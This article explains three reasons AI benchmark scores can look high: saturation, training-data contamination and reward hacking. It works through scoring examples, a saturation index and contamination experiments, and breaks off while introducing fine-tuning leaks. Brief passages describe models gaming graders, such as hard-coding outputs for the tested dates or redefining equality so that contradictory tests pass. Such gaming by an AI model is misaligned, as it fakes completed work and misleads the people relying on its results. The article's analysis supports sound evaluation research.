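# Saturation, contamination and reward hacking: three separate explanations of high AI benchmark scores

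## What does it mean to say that a benchmark score is inflated?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, adds that a community of researchers typically chooses the tasks and metrics as a shared framework. Benchmarks have shaped the field for decades. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a speech-to-text benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency showed in 1987 that the most advanced AI of the day did no better than simple statistical methods, which helped bring on a long funding shortage. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and set off the deep learning boom.

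Critics today commonly explain a model's very high score in one of three ways. The first is saturation, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the benchmark no longer separates them. The second is training-data contamination, meaning that the questions or answers were in the model's training data. The third is reward hacking, in which the model gets the score without doing the intended work, for instance by exploiting a gap in the grading. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, the computer scientist Reiter lists all three among his complaints about how the field measures performance. The three explanations are easy to confuse, since each is a reason to be less impressed by the score. But only contamination and reward hacking can make a score too high, and seeing why requires an idea of what the right score would have been.

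### One exam question and one coding task

Suppose a benchmark contains this question: "What net force accelerates a 2-kilogram object at 3 metres per second squared?" The options are (A) 1.5, (B) 5, (C) 6 and (D) 9 newtons. This question is one item. The grader is whatever decides whether an answer passes, which for this item is a line in an answer key with the letter C on it. The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks, tools and limits during the test. For a multiple-choice question, it mostly just sends the text, collects the reply and finds the letter in it.

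A coding item is more complicated. The model gets a copy of a software project and a report that a function for counting the days between two dates gives wrong answers in leap years. The harness lets the model open files, run commands and edit the code until it finishes or runs out of time. The grader is a set of unit tests, small programs that call the function with known inputs and compare the results with the correct answers. One test gives the function the dates 28 February and 1 March 2024. The correct answer is 2, but the broken function returns 1. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified similarly. Its items are real problem reports from popular Python projects, and a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any others.

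Graders can also be people, or other AI models working from a written marking scheme. Code is faster and cheaper than either, though it may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form.

Terminology varies between writers. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses "evaluation" where others use "benchmark". Anthropic distinguishes an evaluation harness, which runs the test, from an agent harness, or scaffold, which lets the model use tools and act.

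The harness matters because a score depends on more than the model. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe a score as a joint property of at least five things: the model, the harness, the effort the tester allows (such as attempts and computing time), the sample of cases, and whether the model had already been exposed to the material. They point out that leaderboards publish only the model and the score.

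### Where the trouble gets in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two stages of model training that matter here. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material, much of it from across the internet. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model to improve similar predictions in the future.

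Contamination enters through this data. If the physics question sits on a public web page with "Answer: C" beneath it, and the page ends up in the training set, pretraining makes the model more likely to continue that question with C, whether or not it can multiply 2 by 3. Benchmark items can also leak into the data used in later training stages.

In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model produces an output, a procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers often use verifiable rewards, where a program can check that the answer matches or the tests pass. Such a program resembles a benchmark's grader and can have the same gaps. Suppose the model can read the date test and writes code that returns 2 for exactly those two dates, without fixing the leap-year error. If this earns the same reward as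 a real fix, training reinforces it just as much. Reiter writes that machine-learning systems look for ways to optimise a reward and do not distinguish cheating from solving the problem in a useful way. A model that learns such a habit in training can repeat it on a benchmark whose items it has never seen.

### Inflation as a counterfactual

Angulo and colleagues open with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. Without the key, the first student would still score 92%, while the second would presumably score less. That drop is the inflation in the second student's score. More generally, inflation is the part of a score that would be lost if the only way to pass each item were to use the ability the designers set out to measure.

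This definition is causal, and it has a precedent in the theory of testing. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, adopts the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's standard that a test validly measures an ability if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. The chapter's example of a failure is a coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site. Its scores barely change between runs and pass every check of internal consistency, but the top models are exactly those whose training data included the site. Those models are repeating solutions from memory, so repeating the test would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading score.

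The chapter also writes a model's result on an item as Y = λθ + γN + z, where θ is the ability, N is another cause that affects many items at once, z is whatever is specific to that item, and λ and γ are the weights on θ and N. The chapter's examples of N include a preference for certain answer positions, and memory of leaked answers would also count. If nobody can observe N, results from a single benchmark cannot separate it from θ, so estimating inflation requires evidence beyond the score.

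Whether a score is inflated depends on what ability the designers set out to measure. If a benchmark tests whether a model can recall the world's capitals, a model that learned them in training has that ability, and its score isn't inflated. Angulo and colleagues likewise count prior access as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score through something other than the claimed capability. A method the designers didn't foresee doesn't necessarily inflate a score either. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a simulated flight-booking task and got a better result for the customer, which the grader marked as a failure. Whether that was skill or evasion depends on what the task was for, which a definition of inflation can't determine.

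The word "only" also matters. A model may have seen the physics question in training and still be able to work it out. In that case, exposure, meaning that the model saw the item, adds nothing to the score. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a stricter condition, treating a strong result as a sign of wider ability only if the model did not train on benchmark data at all. This is a sensible precaution because outsiders can rarely tell whether exposure raised a score, but failing to meet the condition does not prove inflation. Gaming, likewise, inflates a score only on items the model would otherwise have failed. If reviewers catch a model gaming 70 items, and it would have solved 30 of them with the loophole closed, the inflation is 40 items.

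In one case, the counterfactual doesn't need to be estimated. Reiter describes an experiment by Zhong and colleagues that used deliberately wrong unit tests, such as a pair that requires the same function to return both 4 and 5 when given the number 2. No correct program can pass both tests, but some models did, for example by redefining the equality check so that it always returned true. A model using only the intended ability would score zero on such items, so every pass is inflation.

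### Adding up a score

On an ordinary benchmark the passes are a mixture, and errors run in both directions. Here is an invented benchmark of 1,000 items.

| What happened | Items | Grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Solved as intended and accepted | 700 | Pass |
| Solved as intended but wrongly rejected | 50 | Fail |
| Passed only through exposure | 60 | Pass |
| Passed only by gaming the grader | 40 | Pass |
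| Neither solved nor passed | 150 | Fail |

The number of passes equals the items solved as intended, plus those passed only through exposure, plus those passed only through hacking, minus those solved but wrongly rejected. That is 750 + 60 + 40 − 50 = 800, a score of 80%. The model solved 750 items as intended, so its true rate is 75%.

The score is therefore 5 percentage points too high, because the 100 unearned passes added 10 points and the 50 wrong rejections removed 5. Inflation in the counterfactual sense is the full 10 points, since the score would fall to 70% if both illegitimate routes were closed and the over-strict grading were left as it is. Correcting the grading as well would bring the score back up to 75%. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses "performance inflation" for reported scores that overstate genuine capability, which in this example would be the 5-point gap.

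A model could also score 80% in other ways. It might have solved exactly 800 items and had all of them accepted, or solved 850 and had 50 wrongly rejected. Rankings can also be wrong. A rival that solves 780 items, with every one accepted and no unearned passes, scores 78% and ranks below the model in the table, even though that model solved 30 fewer items.

The sum is a simplification. It leaves out lucky guesses, which are also inflation by the same definition. A model that guesses at random on 400 four-option questions will pass about 100 of them. The sum also omits answers that a model finds during the test, for instance on the web, because researchers disagree about how to classify them. And if a leaked item also has a gameable grader, a model may still pass it after one of those problems is fixed, so the two middle rows of a real table could not always be separated cleanly.

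Wrong rejections are easy to overlook because low scores seldom raise suspicions of cheating, but they can have a large effect. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the computed results of scientific papers, and Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it. One grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed such bugs and moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Not all of that rise should be counted as wrong rejections. Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard*, the public leaderboard, describes the grading errors as few and reports that the new scaffold drastically outperformed the old one. When a model fails an item because its scaffold limits it, the failure is real in that run, even though the same model would pass with a better scaffold.

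Rejections can affect some models more than others. In a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, some tasks asked the model to reach a stated threshold, but the grader required it to exceed that threshold. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction lost marks and did worse than those that ignored it.

### Two routes and a condition

Exposure and gaming can explain how a particular model passed a particular item. For example, it had seen the answer, or it disabled the test. Saturation can't explain this, because it is a condition of the whole benchmark relative to current models. A benchmark is saturated when testers can no longer tell the best models apart statistically and those models' scores are near the highest level the benchmark allows. The same thousand items may be saturated this year even though they were far too hard for models two years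 ago.

A benchmark can be saturated without any of its scores being inflated. Suppose five leading models each solve about 980 of the 1,000 items, all in the intended way. The benchmark is no longer useful for choosing among them, but all five scores are accurate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that saturation does not prove a benchmark invalid but does weaken the inference from a small difference in scores to a meaningful difference in capability. Scores can also be inflated on a benchmark that is far from saturated. If a model passes 300 of the 1,000 items, 100 of them only because the answers leaked, its score is badly inflated even though there is plenty of room left at the top.

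In the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, testers check for saturation when surveying which benchmarks to use, consider the risk of contamination when judging a benchmark's quality, and look for exploited loopholes when reading transcripts of a run.

One of the three can still contribute to another. *The Benchmark Ceiling* calls contamination a "related but distinct" problem that speeds up saturation, which makes sense, since unearned passes push scores towards the top sooner. Better measurement can also push scores towards the top. Princeton HAL declared CORE-Bench solved after the change of scaffold and the corrected grading.

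## When is a benchmark saturated, and are its scores then wrong?

Writers on AI use "saturated" loosely to mean that models have reached human level, that scores have stopped rising, or that one model has come close to 100%. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use the stricter definition given earlier, which requires the top models to be statistically alike and close to the highest level the benchmark allows. They call that level the empirical ceiling and infer it from the scores models have reached.

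Saturated scores are accurate when the models have mastered the task, as in the earlier example of five models that each solved about 980 of 1,000 items. But faulty items may stop all the models at the same level, which makes the scores too low. Or the test may have too few items to show how the models differ, so each score is a fair but rough estimate and the ranking means little.

### Saturation, stagnation and human level

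Suppose five leading models all score between 41% and 43% on a benchmark of 1,000 items. Testers can't tell them apart, but more than half the items remain unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. It can come from a weakness shared by current models, noise in the evaluation or a defect in the benchmark, and a new generation of models may end it. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as a case where a breakthrough in model design can separate the scores. The researchers concede that stagnation is often hard to distinguish from saturation, because reliable estimates of the noise and of the ceiling are rare.

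Their definition leaves out human performance. Human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and two models that both beat people may still differ clearly from each other. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same series, tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Yet it scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its reasoning between requests. Passing human level therefore did not show whether the model was near the top of the scale.

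OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, citing the 99.9% score. This is the everyday sense of the word. Under the two-condition definition, a single model can't saturate a benchmark, because the definition depends on whether several top models can still be told apart.

### The saturation index

To measure this, Akhtar and colleagues built an index from leaderboard scores. It starts from the uncertainty in one score. If a model passes a share s of n items, and those items are a random sample of all the items the designers might have written, then a different sample would have given a slightly different score. The usual estimate of that variation, the standard error, is √(s(1 − s)/n). The researchers replace n with a smaller effective size, m:

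m = n^a, with a between 0 and 1 (normally 0.5)

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/m)

Next they take the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth-best model's, s₅. They chose five because most of the benchmarks they studied had scores for five to seven recent, capable models. The uncertainties of the two scores combine like this:

SE(gap) = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R, a signal-to-noise ratio:

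R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE(gap)

If R is no more than 1.96, the top models count as statistically alike at the conventional 95% level. The last step turns R into a number between 0 and 1:

Index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows. The researchers call saturation very low below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high from 0.9 up.

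On a hypothetical benchmark of 500 items, the best model scores 80.9% and the fifth-best scores 78%, a gap of 2.9 points, or between 14 and 15 items.

| | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective size m | 22.4 | 500 |
| Standard error of the gap | 12.1 points | 2.55 points |
| R | 0.24 | 1.14 |
| Index | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Label | Very high | Low |

The label differs by three steps between the two columns, although the scores are the same. With a = 0.5, a 500-item test counts as if it had about 22 items, so the fifth model would have to trail the best one by about 26 points for the formula to count them as different. With a = 1, a gap of about 5 points would be enough.

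The reason for shrinking n is practical. The benchmarks in the study ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest would have had tiny standard errors and very low index values. Some reduction is also statistically defensible, because items in one benchmark tend to resemble each other and so carry less independent information than the same number of unrelated items would. But the reduction from 500 items to 22 isn't based on the properties of any particular benchmark.

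The labels don't line up with the statistical test either. An R of 1.96 gives an index of only 0.02, so in the table the top models are statistically alike in both columns, including the one with the label "low". The same thing happens with real benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the top five models were spread over 11.4 points, which gave an R of 1.23 and an index of 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues describe this benchmark as still discriminating strongly between models, although 1.23 is well short of their own threshold of 1.96. (With a = 1, R would be about 8.7, and the description would be plainly right.)

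MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, has the opposite problem. Its top five scores lie between 98.2% and 99.2%, and with a = 0.5 its index is 0.92. With a = 1 the index would drop to about 0.14, or "low", even though the best model misses only four questions.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much these choices mattered across all their benchmarks. Raising a from 0.5 to 1 left only 18.3% of benchmarks with the same label, and lowering it to 0 left only 23.3%. Using the top three models instead of the top five left 48.3% with the same label. Most benchmarks that changed label moved to a neighbouring one, and the order of the benchmarks was much steadier, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. The index is therefore a reasonable way to compare how tightly top scores are bunched on different benchmarks, but a poor way to decide whether a given benchmark has passed a saturation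 threshold.

The index also covers only half of the definition. Its formula uses the best score so far in place of an independent estimate of the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition, even if it scores 30%. LiveBench, which its maintainers update regularly to limit leaks, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues read this as stagnation. Anyone using the index to call a benchmark saturated has to check separately how much of the benchmark remains unsolved.

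### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports and model cards that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, which used 190 benchmarks. The team kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring rules, regular use and reasonably current leaderboards, added others to fill gaps, such as in language coverage, and ended up with 60. Of these, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 had 0.9 or more. The index doesn't test whether scores have reached the ceiling, so the safest reading is that the top models were closely bunched on about half of these benchmarks. Some of the 29 are stagnant, as LiveBench is.

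Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the more consistent factors in a regression that considered many properties together. The researchers suggest that older benchmarks are more saturated because developers repeatedly optimise their models against a fixed target. A simpler explanation also fits the data, which is that models have improved a lot in five years while the old tests have stayed the same. A benchmark's citation count, a rough measure of its popularity, was not significantly related to saturation once the researchers allowed for age.

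Benchmarks with more items had lower index values, but this result needs more caution than it gets in the paper, because the number of items is part of the index's formula. For the same scores, a larger n makes the standard error smaller, which makes R larger and the index lower. Some of the association would therefore appear whatever the benchmarks were like.

Several features expected to protect benchmarks from saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with fixed options. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were also younger (33 months old on average, against 49), which may explain the difference. But benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age.

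The finding most likely to be repeated is that private test sets don't slow saturation. In their slides, Akhtar and Reuel list it under "myth busting" and write that such sets have no protective effect once the general character of the items becomes known. But the study compares 56 public benchmarks with only 4 private ones, which is too few to show very much. Even the result most favourable to private sets, with none of the 4 private benchmarks saturated and 29 of the 56 public ones saturated, would have missed the usual 5% threshold, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Comparing the index values themselves could be somewhat more sensitive than this count, but it would still rest on four private benchmarks. The study gives no evidence that private sets slow saturation and very little evidence against it. A private test set also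 would not prevent saturation that comes from models getting better.

### Too few items

A benchmark can stop being able to rank models long before the models have nothing left to learn. With a = 1 in the standard error, it takes about 3,100 questions to separate two models that score around 80% and differ by 2 points. Comparing the models question by question can reduce that number, because the questions on which they agree drop out of the comparison, but many benchmarks have only a few hundred questions.

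FrontierMath is an extreme case. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built it from original problems that typically take a specialist mathematician hours or days. The hardest part, Tier 4, at first had 50 problems, 48 of them private, so one problem was worth about 2 points. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI's results page for that version, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 19%, plus or minus 6 points. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's account of a contest between several models, reports that GPT-5 Pro took the record by a single problem, a lead that Epoch called statistically insignificant. The model ran twice and solved six problems each time, for a total of eight different problems.

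None of this makes a score of 13% wrong. It is an unbiased estimate with a wide margin of error, so it would be a mistake to treat a difference of one problem as a difference in ability. These models were also nowhere near a ceiling. When models score near the top of a small test, this imprecision is easy to mistake for equal ability.

Adding items helps only if they are of the right difficulty. *The Benchmark Ceiling* uses a simple model in which an item's power to distinguish between models is φ(θ − c)(1 − z). Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models, z is the degree to which developers or models already know the item, and φ is a function that peaks when difficulty and ability are equal. Items that are far too easy or far too hard contribute almost nothing, because either every model passes them or every model fails them. If five leading models all pass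 the same 950 items in a benchmark of 1,000, only the other 50 can distinguish between them.

As models improve, more useful information comes from the hardest items, which are also the most expensive to write. That would help explain why expert-written benchmarks last longer in Akhtar and colleagues' data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* takes its evidence about the cost of experts from micro1, a company that supplies them, but the claim that the hardest items become more informative doesn't depend on that evidence.

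### Faulty items

Suppose that 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have the wrong answer in the key. Models that solve every item correctly will all score 90%. The benchmark is then saturated by the two-condition definition, because the models' scores are alike and as high as the benchmark allows, but those scores are 10 points too low.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* records that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. After a human review, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of all problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original 50.

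These errors are hard to find because so few people can check the problems. The consultancy Digital Applied reports in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that earlier human reviews had suggested an error rate of only about one in twenty. When several models agree on a long numerical answer that differs from the key, that can be a sign that the key is wrong. For example, one public problem was worded incorrectly, and several models had been giving 281718171540, the correct answer to the question as written.

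Digital Applied also relays Epoch's finding that the second version raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same. Its clearest example is GPT-5.5, which went from about 35% on the old Tier 4 to 72.5% on the new one, though Digital Applied points out that the two figures come from different reports. It attributes most of the rise to the corrections, but part of it probably came from different settings or from chance. A score of 35% on 48 private problems is 17 passes. At least 29 of those problems were sound, and at most 12 were faulty and later corrected. To reach 72.5% through the corrections alone, GPT-5.5 would have had to solve all 12 corrected problems while solving only 17 of the 29 sound ones, which is unlikely.

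Faulty items can also distort forecasts. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated how much of the benchmark the models of that time could solve with unlimited attempts. Epoch pooled many runs and found that returns diminished quickly. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. Some of this apparent limit on the models may have come from wrong answers in the answer key, since Epoch had not yet found most of the errors. By June 2026, the leading models were scoring about 87% on the corrected version of the three easier tiers.

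Many benchmarks besides FrontierMath have flaws. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems of some kind in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, and they mention SWE-bench Verified, where some tests reject working solutions.

### Mastery

When FrontierMath Tier 4 was new, in July 2025, the best model, o4-mini, scored 6.3%, according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, which corresponds to 40 of its 41 private problems. OpenAI called this saturation too. Vellum, a software company, reproduced the scores from OpenAI's announcement, which also put Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 at 87.8% (36 problems each) and Claude Opus 5 at 73.2% (30 problems).

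By the stricter definition, Tier 4 was not quite saturated at that point. Astra's lead over the two Fable models has an R of about 1.7 with a = 1, so those three are statistically alike. Its lead over Opus 5 has an R of about 3.3, which is a clear difference. But the tier was already useless for comparing Astra with a better model, because the better model could solve at most one more problem.

Whether 97.6% reflects mathematical ability depends partly on who had seen the problems. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, and that Epoch held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. The difference isn't statistically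 significant, and it is the opposite of what an advantage from access would suggest.

Access to the shared problems could not by itself have produced Astra's score of 97.6%. Even if all 7 problems that Epoch removed had come from the 20 it was holding back, 13 of those would remain. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it must have solved at least 12 that OpenAI had never had, assuming that Epoch kept the same problems back in the new version.

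Astra reached the ceiling on Tier 4's 41 problems, but research mathematics includes much harder ones. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). People and AI systems have since solved 17 of them between them, according to Epoch AI (2026).

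A model with a high score can also be unreliable. Suppose a model answers 97% of the questions on an easy benchmark correctly on a single try. It might always answer the same 97% correctly and always fail the rest, so over five tries it would get 97% of the questions right every time. Or it might have a 3% chance of getting any question wrong on each try, in which case it would get only about 86% of the questions right all five times (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). A tester who asks each question once can't distinguish between these two cases.

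## What is training-data contamination, and how much does it raise a score?

Training-data contamination is the presence of benchmark items, their answers or close equivalents in a model's training data. In controlled experiments, its effect on scores has varied from nothing to almost the full range of possible scores. The effect depends on how many items leaked, how often the model saw them, what it learned afterwards and whether it could have solved them anyway.

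### Four ways into the training data

Angulo and colleagues published a taxonomy in August 2026 that separates four routes of contamination by what the leaked information is about. Suppose a hospital group writes a private benchmark in which a model reads about a patient with a rare disease and must name the gene responsible.

Direct contamination occurs when a benchmark item itself gets into the training data. For example, an employee might upload the questions and answers to a public website, where a crawler collecting training text copies them. Exposure counts as direct if keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented it, so translated and reworded copies count too.

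A model may have trained on the sources of a test's questions even if the questions themselves stay secret. If the hospital wrote its questions from published case reports, a model trained on those reports can match the symptoms to a memorized diagnosis. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative contamination. They consider it endemic in fields such as medicine, law and cybersecurity, where experts have to document the right answer publicly before anyone can build a test from it.

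Temporal contamination occurs when a model has to predict an outcome that its training data already includes. For example, a question might present the evidence available in 2020 and ask which gene researchers would go on to identify. A model with training data up to 2025 may have been trained on reports of the discovery, even if the question is new and shares no wording with anything in the data.

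Finally, a new test item can follow a pattern that is very common in the training data. Angulo and colleagues call this distributional contamination and give newly written math word problems as an example. Models that score well on these problems often fail when someone changes the names or numbers, or adds an irrelevant clause.

A private test set prevents only direct contamination. Keeping the hospital's questions secret does nothing about the case reports, the news of the discovery or the thousands of similar problems already in the data. For derivative contamination, the remedy is to trace the sources and write items that require combining several of them. For temporal contamination, it is to ask about matters that were still unresolved when the training data ended. For distributional contamination, it is to vary the items in ways that shouldn't matter and report how much the score changes.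 All this follows from what secrecy can and can't block. The taxonomy does not measure how many points each route adds. (Its fifth type, answers that a model finds during the test, has nothing to do with training data.)

### Exposure, recall and effect

People who allege contamination often merge three claims: that a test item was in the training data (exposure), that the model can reproduce it (recall), and that this turned a fail into a pass (effect). Each claim needs its own evidence, and the figures for each can be very different.

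MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 of its questions and found both substantial matching text and the correct answer for 13.8% of them. They then tested six models for recall, for example by hiding a word in the question or one of the wrong options and asking the model to supply it. On average, these tests flagged 72.5% of the questions. They also reworded a separate set of 100 questions to describe key things indirectly instead of naming them, and average accuracy fell by 7.0 points.

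None of these figures measures how much contamination raised scores. The web search shows that a page exists, but not that any model trained on it. A correct guess at a blanked word is weak evidence of memorization because a model can often infer the word from context, as in "Newton's second ___ of motion". Scores may have dropped after rewording partly because the new questions were harder or less clear. GPT-4o, which wrote them, scored 8.9 points higher on its own plain paraphrases than on the originals. The paper also reports an estimated gain of about 4 points from contamination, but Reddy M and Karmakar got this by multiplying accuracy by the share of matched questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4. The estimate rests on an assumed effect, since nobody compared a model with and without the exposure.

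A model can also fail a test item that was in its training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studied Olmo 3, a model with public training data, and found at least 49.5% of the test items of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in its reinforcement learning data. The model scored only 36.9% on ZebraLogic. Even if every puzzle it solved was a leaked one, it still failed about a quarter of the leaked puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed the leak.

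For most models, outsiders can't tell whether the training data included test questions. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data, and third parties can't calculate them without access to the training data. Angulo and colleagues checked 38 documents, including developers' reports on their models, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Only 5% fully described their controls against direct contamination, and none covered every route by which contamination can occur.

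### Calculating the effect

Let e be the share of a benchmark's items that the model saw in training. Let p₁ be its pass rate on those items, and p₀ the pass rate it would have had on the same items without the exposure. Then:

inflation = e × (p₁ − p₀)

In the invented benchmark of 1,000 items described earlier, 60 passes came only from exposure, which inflated the score by 6 percentage points. That could mean 200 items were exposed and the pass rate on them rose by 30 points, or 80 items were exposed and the pass rate on them rose by 75 points.

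If 90% of a benchmark's items leaked, the inflation would depend on how many of those items a model could have passed anyway. A strong model might pass 98% of them without exposure and 99% with it, so its score would rise by 0.9 × 1, or 0.9 points. A weak model might pass 40% without exposure and also 99% with it, so its score would rise by 0.9 × 59, or about 53 points.

For a finished model, p₀ is unknown, and a high score doesn't prove that it was high. But the score does limit how much contamination could have raised it, if we know what share of the items leaked. Suppose a model scores 97%, half the items leaked, and the leaked items are about as hard as the others. In the worst case, the model passed every leaked item, so all its failures were in the other half, where it failed 6%. Its true rate is then 94%, so the inflation is at most 3 points. If 90% of the items leaked, the same score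 could mean that the model failed 30% of the remaining items, and the inflation could be as much as 27 points. In general, for a score S and a leaked share e, the inflation is at most e(1 − S)/(1 − e).

The formula assumes that seeing one item helps only with that item. This isn't always true.

### Planting a test set in the training data

The most direct way to find p₁ and p₀ is to train models with and without a leak. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, using the 5,000 competition problems in the MATH test set. They trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set, including its worked solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths) and had to write out their own solutions.

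With 10 copies or fewer, pass rates stayed close to those of the uncontaminated models, which solved almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies, they jumped to near the maximum. The researchers then reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. Either change brought the pass rate back to almost zero. The models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics, so contamination accounted for almost the entire score.

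The researchers also measured loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct solutions. For almost all the models, a single copy reduced the loss below the level that the researchers estimated unlimited computing power could reach on clean data. But the pass rate hardly changed, because this recall helped the models predict each next piece of a solution without enabling them to produce a whole one.

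Reciting a long solution is difficult because one wrong step can throw the model off. If a model has a 99% chance of continuing correctly at each token (a word or part of a word), it will complete a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution about 2% of the time. The most contaminated models overcame this by becoming more certain with each token, but only when they chose tokens with little or no randomness. At a common setting with more randomness, their accuracy fell by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with little contamination.

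Multiple-choice questions need fewer copies, perhaps because the model only has to favour the right option. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks in training data and kept 10,000 others out. These are the accuracies for two of their models, which trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for spending a fixed computing budget:

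| Copies of each question | 124 million parameters | 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2% | 52.1% |
| 4 | 48.1% | 67.6% |
| 12 | 56.9% | 82.3% |
| 144 | 96.5% | 95.4% |

The row for 0 copies gives p₀ and the other rows give p₁. Four copies raised the larger model's accuracy by 15.5 points on the questions it had seen. If a tenth of a benchmark leaked this way, the total score would rise by about 1.6 points. The smaller model gained only 5.9 points from four copies, which fits the general finding that larger models memorise more.

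But models can also forget what they memorised. Bordt and colleagues exposed a 124-million-parameter model to benchmark questions, then continued training it on new data for five times the rule-of-thumb amount. Afterwards, even questions it had seen 144 times gave it no advantage. When the team kept reusing the same 100 million tokens instead of new data, some of the advantage remained. In another experiment, they inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

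*The Contamination Paradox* offers an explanation of why leaks raise scores a lot in some experiments and very little in others. How much of a test set a model memorises depends on how many parameters it has and on how much memorising the test set would reduce its overall training loss. If developers add more data but keep the number of copies of the test set the same, the test set becomes a smaller share of the training data, and memorising it reduces the loss by less.

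### Exposure in fine-tuning

The effect of a leak in pretraining can fade as the model trains on more data. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of selected examples. A leak at this stage may have little new data after it, so its effect may fade less. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of leaks during fine-tuning.

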